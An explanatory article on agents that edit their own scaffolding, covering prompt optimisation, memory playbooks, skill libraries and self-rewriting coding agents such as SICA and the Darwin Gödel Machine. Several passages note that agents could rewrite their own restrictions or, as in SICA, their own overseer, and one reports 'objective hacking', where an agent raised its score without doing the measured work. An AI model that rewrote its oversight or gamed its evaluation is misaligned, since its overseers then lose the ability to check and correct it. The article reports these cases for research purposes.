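# Self-modifying scaffolding around language models: capability growth and human oversight

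## What is the scaffolding around a language model, and when does it modify itself?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training that normally stay the same once the model is in use. On its own, a model cannot open files, run programs or remember work from earlier sessions. Developers therefore surround it with ordinary software called a scaffold (many papers say "harness"). The scaffold supplies instructions, stores notes, runs commands and feeds the results back to the model. A model that uses a scaffold to work step by step towards a goal is called an agent.

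Since about 2023, researchers have built agents that edit their own scaffolds. The model's weights stay frozen, but the agent rewrites its instructions, adds tools or alters the code that decides what happens next, and it starts its next task from the edited version. A scaffold that an agent can change in this lasting way is called self-modifying. For example, in *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B revise its own scaffold, and its pass rate on command-line tasks whose logs it had never seen rose from 23.8% to 38.1%.

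### An agent as weights plus scaffold

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) write a self-improving system as a pair (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the changeable scaffold. They compare the system to a craftsman who can make more by re-equipping his workshop but cannot change the skill of his hands.

In one case they describe, a coding agent is repairing a program, but one of the program's tests is flaky, meaning that it passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code hasn't changed. The agent therefore can't tell whether a repair has worked. It writes a short script that runs the test isolated from whatever disturbs it, and can then check its repairs. If the agent also saves the script in the folder from which every later session loads its tools, it adds a file to C without changing W, and can use the script in later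 sessions without having to write it again.

A survey from July 2026 divides the scaffold into four parts. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, use other letters for the same pair, but the division carries over directly:

- Prompts are the standing instructions that the model receives with every task.
- Memory is the store of past experience, together with the rules for writing to it and looking things up in it.
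- Tools are outside programs that the model can call, and the format in which it must call them.
- Control code is the remaining logic, which routes and schedules the work and enforces safety constraints.

The agent could change any of these in response to the flaky test. It might add a line to its prompt about rerunning failed tests in isolation, or a memory entry recording which test is flaky and why. The script is a tool, and a rule that runs it before the agent may submit any repair would be control code. The choice matters because the model may fail to follow a line in its prompt, whereas control code runs regardless of what the model writes.

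The boundary of the scaffold is less settled. Zhang and colleagues note in *Self-Harness* that no definition is generally accepted, and they include verification rules and permission policies in their own list of components. On that reading, and on the survey's, the restrictions placed on an agent are part of C, so an agent with write access to all of C could rewrite its own restrictions. Partly for this reason, designers usually prevent the agent from changing some components. In *Self-Harness*, the agent cannot change the evaluator, meaning the tests or judge that score a modified scaffold and determine whether it is kept.

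### Which changes count

People say "the AI learned to do it" about at least four different events, and only one of them is a change to the scaffold. The flaky test looks different in each.

| Event | What changes | With the flaky test |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting within one conversation | The text the model is working from at that moment | The agent notices the random failures and reruns the test a few times; the session ends and nothing remains |
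| A lasting change to the scaffold | C | The agent saves the isolation script, and later sessions load it |
| Training during use | W, often through a small add-on to the weights | A training step on the session's record makes the model likelier to isolate flaky tests; no script need exist |
| Training a new model | A new W replaces the old one | The developer trains a successor on many such records |

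What separates a passing adaptation from a change of scaffold is persistence. Ren and colleagues set apart the agent's temporary state (the conversation so far, half-finished plans, short-term working memory), which the system normally discards when a task ends. Self-improvement, on their definition, requires the agent to commit something durable. For a scaffold the rule is

C(t+1) = U( C(1), …, C(t); E(t) ),  W(t+1) = W(t).

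Here E(t) is the evidence that the agent's own run produced at step t, such as logs, test results, critiques or proposed edits, and U is the procedure that turns this evidence into an edit. The formula includes earlier versions of C because the system needs one to return to if an edit turns out badly. An agent that writes a hundred repairs and submits the best one has not modified itself, because it has used more computing power without changing C.

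Training during use is most easily confused with a change of scaffold, since both can happen while a system is working and both last. According to the survey, scaffold edits are faster and easier to reverse, and they remain explicit, so a person can open the file and read them. Training is slower and costs more, but the changes it makes are more stable and carry across tasks. Problems with scaffold edits include false or malicious entries in memory and tools whose meaning drifts over time.

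Some systems change both the scaffold and the weights. In Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues' *SIA* (2026), a supervising agent chooses at each step between rewriting the scaffold and training the weights. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), an engineering framework that holds the weights fixed, notes growing interest in designing the two together. Once a scaffold has permission to start a training run, W is no longer frozen and the simple picture above no longer applies.

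The boundary between reasoning and toolmaking is also unclear, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to draw it. Writing a new test is ordinary reasoning about a program, but running it is more like acquiring a tool, because it makes it possible to check repairs that nobody could check before. Persistence is easier to determine, since a later session either loads the file or does not.

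### Who does the tuning

For most of the history of agents, engineers tuned the scaffold by hand. They read logs, found what had gone wrong and rewrote a prompt or a tool. In the running example, a person would spot the random failures and write the script. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, were largely built this way. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Self-Harness* that this method scales badly. Each model has its own habits and typical errors, so a scaffold that suits one model may not suit another, and new models arrive quickly.

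The obvious remedy is to have a program do the engineer's job. This program, called the improver (or "meta agent" in some papers), is usually a language model instructed to read the logs of failed runs and propose edits to the scaffold, which an evaluator then scores. In the simplest arrangement, which most work still roughly follows, people write the improver and the agent cannot alter it. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that existing methods mostly change the scaffold that performs tasks, not the mechanism that discovers, selects and rewrites scaffolds.

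Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that a system with a fixed improver can improve only within the limits of that improver's design. Adding a second improver to work on the first creates the same problem for the second, and so on without end. They therefore put the task-solving part and the improver into one program, any part of which the agent may edit.

In the running example, a fixed improver could still add the isolation script. An editable one could also change how it looks for weaknesses, say by rerunning every failed task before treating the failure as real. That edit would solve no task by itself, but it would make every later diagnosis more reliable. Ren and colleagues draw a similar distinction among skills, their word for updates that an agent saves and reuses. Some skills act on tasks, as the isolation script does, and others act on the agent itself,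 as a saved routine for writing such scripts would.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reaches a similar result more directly. In it, one frozen model both solves the tasks and proposes edits to the scaffold. It does these in separate sessions but under the same scaffold, so any edit also changes the system that proposes the next edit.

A single system can combine hand-tuning, tuning by a fixed program, and self-tuning, so it is more useful to ask which parts of the improvement process the agent can modify than to put the whole system in one category. In *Self-Harness*, the model proposes edits while running under its current scaffold, but people wrote the procedure that groups the failures and the rule that accepts or rejects an edit, and both stay fixed. Even in the main experiments of *Hyperagents*, the agent could not change the evaluation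 or the rule that picks which earlier version to build on.

### From proof to testing

The idea of a machine that improves itself is much older than language models. Later writers start from the argument Good (1965) made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good, a statistician, expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its successors would use.

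The argument contains no procedure. In particular, it doesn't explain how a machine would establish that a new design is better than the old one, which turned out to be hard in practice. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. But according to the survey by Ren and colleagues, it depended heavily on its human user to interpret the results and prune the rules that led nowhere.

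Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code and relies on a proof, rather than a person, to decide whether to make a change. A Gödel machine starts with axioms describing its hardware, its initial software, what is known of its environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime. One part of the program works on the current task while another searches through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs. The program carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that rewriting now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is.

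In that comparison, "leaving the code as it is" includes the option to keep searching and find a better rewrite later, so a proof that passes already covers the alternatives. Schmidhuber shows that each accepted rewrite is therefore globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

The machine must therefore ignore even a good improvement if it cannot prove the improvement's value. To adopt the isolation script, for example, it would have to prove that the script raises expected reward over all the programs it will ever be asked to repair. The proof would need axioms that describe those programs and, in a modern agent, the behaviour of a neural network with billions of weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, call such proofs impossible in practice. They keep the self-rewriting but test each change on benchmarks instead.

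Testing edits to the scaffold is now the norm. *Self-Harness*, for example, runs each edited scaffold on two sets of tasks and accepts the edit if the pass rate rises on at least one set and falls on neither. Language models made this approach workable because they can propose sensible edits in words and code, whereas earlier systems had to search through low-level instructions or raw weights.

Testing allows a system to accept many changes that can't be proved to be improvements, but the results cover only the sampled tasks. The isolation script, for example, may hide faults in how components interact, because it runs in isolation the tests meant to catch them. If it does, the pass rate rises and the evaluator keeps the script, even though the programs get worse. A second set of tasks doesn't fully fix this if its scores also help decide which edits are kept, as in *Self-Harness*.

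### Compounding and oversight

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) used a program built on GPT-4 to improve that same program. They described the result as "not completely" recursive self-improvement because the underlying model had not changed. The more telling test is whether gains compound, meaning that each improvement helps the system make later ones that are larger, faster or less resource-intensive. If an agent saves a hundred useful scripts, for example, its gains compound only if those scripts help it write the next one. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, stress this test and judge that existing systems meet it in limited settings but have not yet shown reliable acceleration. Frozen weights presumably also limit how far a system can improve, though Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that progress towards that limit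 need not be smooth.

Self-modifying scaffolding also affects oversight, meaning people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. A new model requires a training run and usually goes through safety tests, but an agent can save a new script without either. An auditor who checks only whether the weights have changed will catch training during use but miss the script. However, the script is a page of code that a competent programmer can read and delete, which isn't possible with a set of weights. How much this helps oversight depends on how many such files the agent writes, how fast it writes them, and whether anyone reads them before the next session loads them.

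## How can a model improve its own prompts and memory?

Prompts and most memories are the easiest parts of a scaffold for a model to edit because they are plain text, and a badly worded sentence doesn't stop the program the way a faulty line of code can.

### The basic loop

Most systems of this kind follow some version of one loop:

1. Run the agent on a batch of tasks.
2. Record a trace of each attempt, including the model's reasoning, the tools it called, what they returned and the final score.
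3. Have the improver diagnose the failures from the traces.
4. Propose a change to the text, such as a new line in the prompt.
5. Test the changed version, ideally on tasks other than those that suggested the change.
6. Keep the change if the score improves, discard it if not, and start again.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) illustrates the middle steps with an error on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. The task is to find how much money a user has sent to roommates since 1 January. The agent searches payment descriptions in Venmo, a payment app, for words such as "rent" and "utilities", and gets a total of 79 instead of the correct 1,068. A model then compares the agent's trace with a correct solution and finds that the agent never checked the Phone app's contact list, which records who is a roommate. It adds a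 line to the agent's notes saying to always use the Phone app's contacts to identify people by relationship, and never to guess from payment descriptions or name patterns.

If the next user wants to split a cable bill among roommates, the line sends the agent straight to the contact list, and it gets the names right. But another user might ask what they paid a plumber whose number they never saved. The payment description is then the only clue, and the line forbids the agent from using it. Step 5 will expose this problem only if the test tasks happen to include a similar case.

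Lessons can also be too narrow. In the same experiments, a rival method, GEPA, produced an AppWorld prompt with instructions to label payment requests "I paid for cable bill." and to file documents from March under "Rome" and those from April under "Santorini". GEPA seems to have turned details of particular training tasks into general rules. The payment label, for example, would be wrong for a user splitting an electricity bill.

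### Rewriting prompts

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to prompts. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, starts from a short prompt and builds up a pool of variants. It splits the training tasks into two sets. In each round it picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a few tasks from the first set. It then shows a model the prompt, the traces, the scores and any text the evaluator produced, such as a compiler's error message. The model may be able to learn from the error message why a program failed, which it couldn't learn from a score of zero alone.

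In GEPA, the model writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better than the original on the same few tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on every task in a second set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on that second set.

The resulting prompts can be long. One system answers questions by searching twice. The starting prompt was a single line asking for a search query, but the final one explains that the second search should look for what the first one missed. For instance, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

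An obvious way to choose which prompt to revise next is to take the best one so far, but the search then tends to get stuck refining a single idea. GEPA instead looks at each task separately. Write S(k, i) for the score of prompt k on task i. A prompt stays eligible if it has the top score on at least one task and no other prompt dominates it, meaning that no other prompt does at least as well on every task and better on one. GEPA then draws the next parent at random, with

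P(k) ∝ number of tasks i for which S(k, i) = max over all j of S(j, i).

One way to choose which prompt to revise is to give each prompt a chance proportional to the number of tasks on which it scores highest. If prompt A leads on six of ten tasks, B on three and C on one, with no ties, C has a 10% chance of being chosen even if its average score is poor. Whatever makes C work well on that one task can then carry over to prompts revised from it. Across four benchmarks, this rule gave a gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average score.

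Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, using 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts at a task). GEPA used about 3,900 rollouts on average and did not change the weights.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting system (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) |
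|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | Delegating queries without leaking private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
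| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA leads partly because GRPO achieved so little here, gaining one point on HotpotQA and losing one on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The comparison is good evidence that, with a few hundred or a few thousand attempts, a model can learn more by reading about its failures than by receiving only a score for each attempt. It doesn't show that better prompts can improve a model more than further training could. Training the weights did better on AIME-2025, where knowing the right procedure probably helps less than mathematical skill.

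Prompt changes, though, have the advantage of working on models whose weights outsiders can't train. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the same benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%. Prompts GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B still gave GPT-4.1 Mini a 9-point gain when the team reused them unchanged.

The same search can also make a model worse. When the team rewarded GEPA for lowering the score, the search produced an instruction that put trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around the request. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

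*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), an important forerunner, kept a population of task prompts, compared them in pairs on 100 sample questions, and replaced each loser with an altered copy of the winner. A model made the copy from the winning prompt P and a "mutation prompt" M, such as a request to rephrase the instruction: P′ = LLM(M + P). Promptbreeder also altered part of its own improver by using a further instruction H to rewrite the mutation prompts: M′ = LLM(H + M). But its basic mutation rewords a prompt without using information about why it failed. With Google's PaLM 2-L, the system reached 83.9% on school mathematics problems using a prompt that was little more than the word "SOLUTION". Few people would have thought of this prompt, and it contains no lesson that a person could read and check.

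### Adding to memory without erasing it

GEPA replaces the whole prompt at each revision. Doing this with a long memory is riskier, because a model asked to rewrite a long text tends to shorten it. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case while testing Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that rewrites its entire memory after each task. At step 60 on AppWorld, the memory held 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the model had compressed the memory to 122 tokens, a failure they call context collapse, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

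Their own method, ACE, stores lessons as separate entries in what they call a playbook, so the model never rewrites the whole memory. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or harmed. One model does three jobs in turn. As Generator, it attempts the task and marks which entries were useful or misleading. As Reflector, it diagnoses the attempt, and as Curator, it writes only the entries that are missing. Ordinary code then adds the new entries to the playbook and merges near-duplicates. The line about the Phone app would be an entry in the playbook.

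With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average score on AppWorld's test tasks from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA raised it to 46.4%. Letting the model rewrite the playbook in full reduced the gain on the easier half of the test from 17.0 points to 3.6. The newer GPT-5.1 gained 6.0 points on that half, though it started from almost the same score as DeepSeek-V3.1.

ACE saves money by leaving out step 5 of the loop. GEPA uses most of its input tokens to check candidate prompts, whereas ACE keeps each lesson and later uses the counts to judge whether it helped. This works if the agent can tell success from failure. On AppWorld, error messages from running code were nearly as useful as correct solutions, and ACE reached 57.2% without the solutions. Labelling figures in financial reports gives no such signal, and the score of an agent that learned as it went, without the right answers, dropped from 70.7%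 to 67.3%. Bad lessons can also do more serious damage than lowering a score, as later cases show.

There is some disagreement about how long these notes should be. Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, do better with long and detailed guidance and can pick out what matters. But Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, his notes from a meeting of software developers, reports that models typically attend to only part of a long input. He also reports that one participant keeps agents.md, the file of standing instructions for a coding agent, under 200 lines. ACE's results give some support for shorter notes. On the financial labelling task, a playbook capped at 10,000 tokens scored 78.6% and one capped at 100,000 scored 78.3%. The best length probably depends on how many separate facts a task requires. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets the system revise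 both the notes and its method of building them, and the notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. The system also needed 4.8 times fewer rollouts than ACE to reach a higher accuracy on the training tasks.

### Skill libraries

A memory can also store procedures that have worked. The idea of a skill library goes back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a GPT-4 agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's current state and writes a short program to do it. The scaffold runs the program and returns any errors, and GPT-4 revises the program for up to four rounds. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the scaffold saves the program in the library with a description of what it does. For each new task, the scaffold retrieves the five programs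 whose descriptions match best, and new programs can call old ones.

The library's effect was clearest on later, harder tasks. Voyager needed about as many attempts to make stone tools with the library as without it (11 and 9), but fewer to make iron tools (21 and 29). Only the full version made a diamond tool, in one run out of three. The team then moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and set it four unfamiliar tasks. It completed all of them in an average of 18 to 21 attempts with its library, compared with 26 to 36 without it. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which succeeded in four of twelve tries with it and none without it. These are small samples from a 2023 model, but the pattern makes sense, because a stored program saves more work when the new task contains the old one.

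### Agents that edit their notes while they work

GEPA finishes its search before anyone uses the winning prompt, but some newer agents make their edits during a job. *Prime Agent*, by Karten, Zhang and Thomas, describes a coding agent that the company Prime Intellect released in August 2026. During a run, the agent can create, read, update and delete its own prompts, memories, skills and sub-agents (copies of itself that it starts to handle parts of the job). The model works through a single tool, a Python session that stays open, and the scaffold saves the complete history to disk. The agent can therefore shorten the text it is working from and still look up what it dropped.

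Prime Agent, which is open source, and Hermes are both general-purpose agents that update their own skills during a session. In *Continual Harness*, Karten tested Hermes against the self-editing component that Prime Agent now uses, with the same model in both. The component scored 20.5% at a cost of $774, while Hermes scored 8.3% at $5,674, so two agents that both maintain their own skills can differ widely in how much they gain from it.

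That test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games that come with no stated rules or goal. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number a person needs when first playing the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). An agent that finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline scores 100%.

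Prime Agent scored 95.5% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to the guide site Agentpedia, this was a best run on the public games, a separate median run scored 95.24%, and the human-expert reference in the launch chart was 95.4%. The same model scored about 30% in the baseline NVIDIA (2026) used for its own agent system, which reached 100%. So the scaffold clearly matters a lot. It is much less clear that the self-editing does, because Strands Agents, a general toolkit for building agents, reached 99.95% with Opus 5 and what its developers call a minimal scaffold.

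### What general scaffolding adds

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, examined which parts of a scaffold matter on the 25 public games. He started with a general agent built on OpenAI's Codex, which could write files, run code and keep notes. Its only game-specific instructions were the benchmark's own description. He compared three variations. The first changed a single instruction so that the agent would stop and report when it was unsure; a script then restated the goal and prompted it to continue. The second also moved the decision to restart a lost game from the agent to the script. The third was a scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3, which organised the agent's records by level and attempt and required it to keep a written account of how the game worked.

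| Model and reasoning effort | General agent (%) | Stop and report (%) | Scripted restarts (%) | Game-specific scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The general agent accounts for most of the score with the strongest model. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 13.3% on the public games without a custom scaffold. The two set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but a workspace with files and code seems to add far more to the score than any later refinement.

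The advantage of the game-specific scaffold shrinks from 26 points in the first row to 8 in the last. However, an agent at 89.6% has only about 10 points left to gain, and the specialised scaffold provides most of that gain, so the smaller advantage doesn't show that stronger models hardly need such help. The scaffold also costs about 70% more to run in the last row on Rodionov's token-based measure, and he could not separate the benefit of better procedures from that of more reasoning.

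People wrote all four scaffolds, so the study does not measure self-editing, but it does show what a self-editing agent might find. The specialised scaffold supplied no extra rules of the games, and the general agent had permission and tools to organise its records in the same way. The benchmark's description also included when to restart a game, yet the general agent did better when a script controlled restarts. In these cases, the useful edit was a procedure that made the agent use the information and tools it already had.

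More experience did not reliably help either. In a separate test, Rodionov had the agent solve seven tutorial mazes before the scored one, and let it keep the conversation and its files. GPT-5.5 did worse after the tutorials at both effort settings, with one score falling from 66.7% to 58.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by about two points at extra-high effort, but at maximum effort the tutorials helped one version of the agent and hurt the other.

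## How can a model rewrite its own tools and control code?

In Rodionov's tests, a person wrote the script that restarted lost games. Other systems let the model write such code and its own tools.

Code can enforce rules that a model might ignore in a prompt, but a mistake in the code can be hard to undo. An agent that puts a bug in its own file editor may be unable to fix the bug, because it needs the editor to do so. A system that edits its own code therefore needs a way to restore a working version.

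### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) introduces SICA, one of the first agents able to edit its entire program. SICA began with tools for opening files, overwriting them and running shell commands, and it could hand parts of a job to sub-agents. An overseer, also a language model, checked every 30 seconds whether the agent had got stuck or strayed from its task, and could cancel the run. The agent could edit all of these parts, including the overseer.

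In each round, SICA runs its newest version on a set of benchmark problems and stores the results in an archive. It then picks the version with the best results so far. That version reads the archive, chooses one improvement and writes it into the code, which produces the newest version for the next round.

"Best" takes account of cost and speed as well as correctness:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

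Neither of the last two terms can fall below zero, and SICA halves the total if the agent runs out of time. An agent that solves a problem for $2 in two minutes gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. One that gives up immediately gets almost 0.5, about as much as one that solves the problem but uses nearly all the money and time. An edit that makes the agent faster or cheaper can therefore raise its score even if the agent solves no more problems.

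Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 rounds, mostly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about $7,000. Their main test was 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real open-source project so that the project's tests pass. The success rate rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, but it was 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. With only 50 tasks, some of this movement is probably chance.

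The agent soon gave itself an editor that changes part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. In round 9, it built a tool that parses a program to find where a given name is defined, and the agent's SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47% in the same round.

The overall gain of 36 points probably overstates how much more capable the agent became. Robeyns and colleagues note that the five-minute time limit lowered the starting score, and that much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. They also chose the best version using the same 50 tasks on which they report the gain, so the gain was not measured on tasks kept out of the improvement loop.

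SICA made little progress on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It often passed these questions straight to o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the steps SICA added to guide the model's reasoning sometimes interrupted it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Because SICA always builds on its best version, early choices have a lasting effect. Robeyns and colleagues found that a poor first idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often led to more variations on the same theme. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang and colleagues developed at about the same time, can return to any working version it has produced. It starts from one simple agent with a command line and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

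1. The system chooses a parent from its archive of agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It suggests one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

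The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score and on how often the system has already built on it:

P(i) ∝ 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the share of tasks that agent i solved, and nᵢ is the number of its children that can edit code. Suppose the archive holds three agents. Agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has four children, B solves 40% and has none, and C solves 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so the system has a 65% chance of picking B next, despite A's better score, a 24% chance of picking A and an 11% chance of picking C.

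Testing is the expensive part, costing about $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks. Each new agent therefore starts with 10 tasks to check whether it can edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. It attempts another 140 only if it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two. The team also ran the DGM on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. There, an agent had to solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to attempt the next 50.

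The agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow. It cannot change the weights, the way the system maintains the archive, or the rule that selects parents, although the later *Hyperagents* lets the agent change more of the improver. The diagnosis also comes from outside the agent, from o1, which sees the private tests that decide whether a fix is correct. Its suggestions could therefore carry an answer into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues told o1 to propose only improvements that would help on any project, and they found no memorised solutions when they read the logs and code changes. A separate experiment with the DGM did produce objective hacking, in which an agent raised its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

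After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%, and 30.7% of the full Polyglot set, up from 14.2%. OpenHands, a leading open-source agent built by people, scored 51.0% on the same SWE-bench tasks with the same model.

Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system to see which parts mattered:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot subset (%) |
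|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive; latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit made every later improvement harder. Only 32.5% of the agents it produced on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. Choosing the best agent every time, as SICA does, worked better but still scored about 10 points below the full system on SWE-bench. A system might keep weaker versions because they can lead to better ones. In the winning line, the agents from rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent.

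When the original agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the improvement didn't require the agent to get better at editing itself. The remaining difference is hard to interpret because the full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed editor or no archive cost about $10,000 each. The full system's result seems repeatable, at least on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

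### What the Darwin Gödel Machine built

The winning SWE-bench agent had a better editor, which could show selected lines of a file and replace a single passage of text. The editor made a replacement only if the passage occurred exactly once, which kept the agent from changing the wrong place.

Another edit added a check on the agent's finished work. If the proposed fix is empty or changes only test files, the control code restores the project to its original state and makes the agent try again, up to three attempts in total. A reader of the code can see that the check recognises a folder named "tests" only at the top level of a project, so it can miss a change confined to tests in a deeper folder. Later edits had the agent produce several solutions, use its earlier attempts when writing new ones, and ask a model to choose the best.

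Since these improvements are ordinary code, other models can use them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot raised other models' scores much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, for example, rose from 35.6% to 36.8%.

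The improvements also carried over between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2% and close to the 30.7% scored by the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. This is probably because SWE-bench rewards careful editing across many files, which is useful for most programming work, whereas a Polyglot exercise mainly requires writing one file from scratch.

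The SICA and DGM results date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. Both systems found improvements that human engineers had already made elsewhere, such as editing by text replacement. An agent built in 2026 usually has these improvements from the start, so a method must find less obvious ones to help it.

### Small edits and regression tests

The DGM keeps weaker agents in case they later prove useful, whereas *Self-Harness* accepts an edit only if tests show that it does no harm. Zhang and colleagues start with a minimal agent that has a short prompt and basic file and shell tools. The agent may change only the file that configures it, which includes its instructions, tools, sub-agents and runtime rules.

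The system first looks for recurring weaknesses. It labels each failed run with what the final test rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general habit behind that behaviour. It then groups failures only if they match on all three labels. For example, two runs may both end without the required output file, one because the agent spent all its time exploring and the other because the agent deleted the file after a failed edit. These failures need different fixes, and grouping them only by the missing file would hide this.

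The model then receives summaries of the most common weaknesses, the successful behaviour it should preserve, and the edits it has already tried. It proposes several different edits, each a small change aimed at one weakness, with a note on the expected effect and risks. The system tests every proposal on two sets of tasks and merges all the edits that pass the acceptance rule described earlier. One set supplies the logs for diagnosis, and the model can't see the other set's logs.

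The table gives before-and-after success rates on the hidden-log tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of varied command-line tasks, such as building software or processing data.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | AppWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

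All nine results improved, but the Terminal-Bench scores come from very few tasks. The percentages imply 21 hidden-log tasks with two attempts at each, so MiniMax gained nine successes in 42 attempts and the other two models gained six. Performance on these "held-out" tasks also affected which edits were kept, so some edits may have passed by luck, which would also raise the final score.

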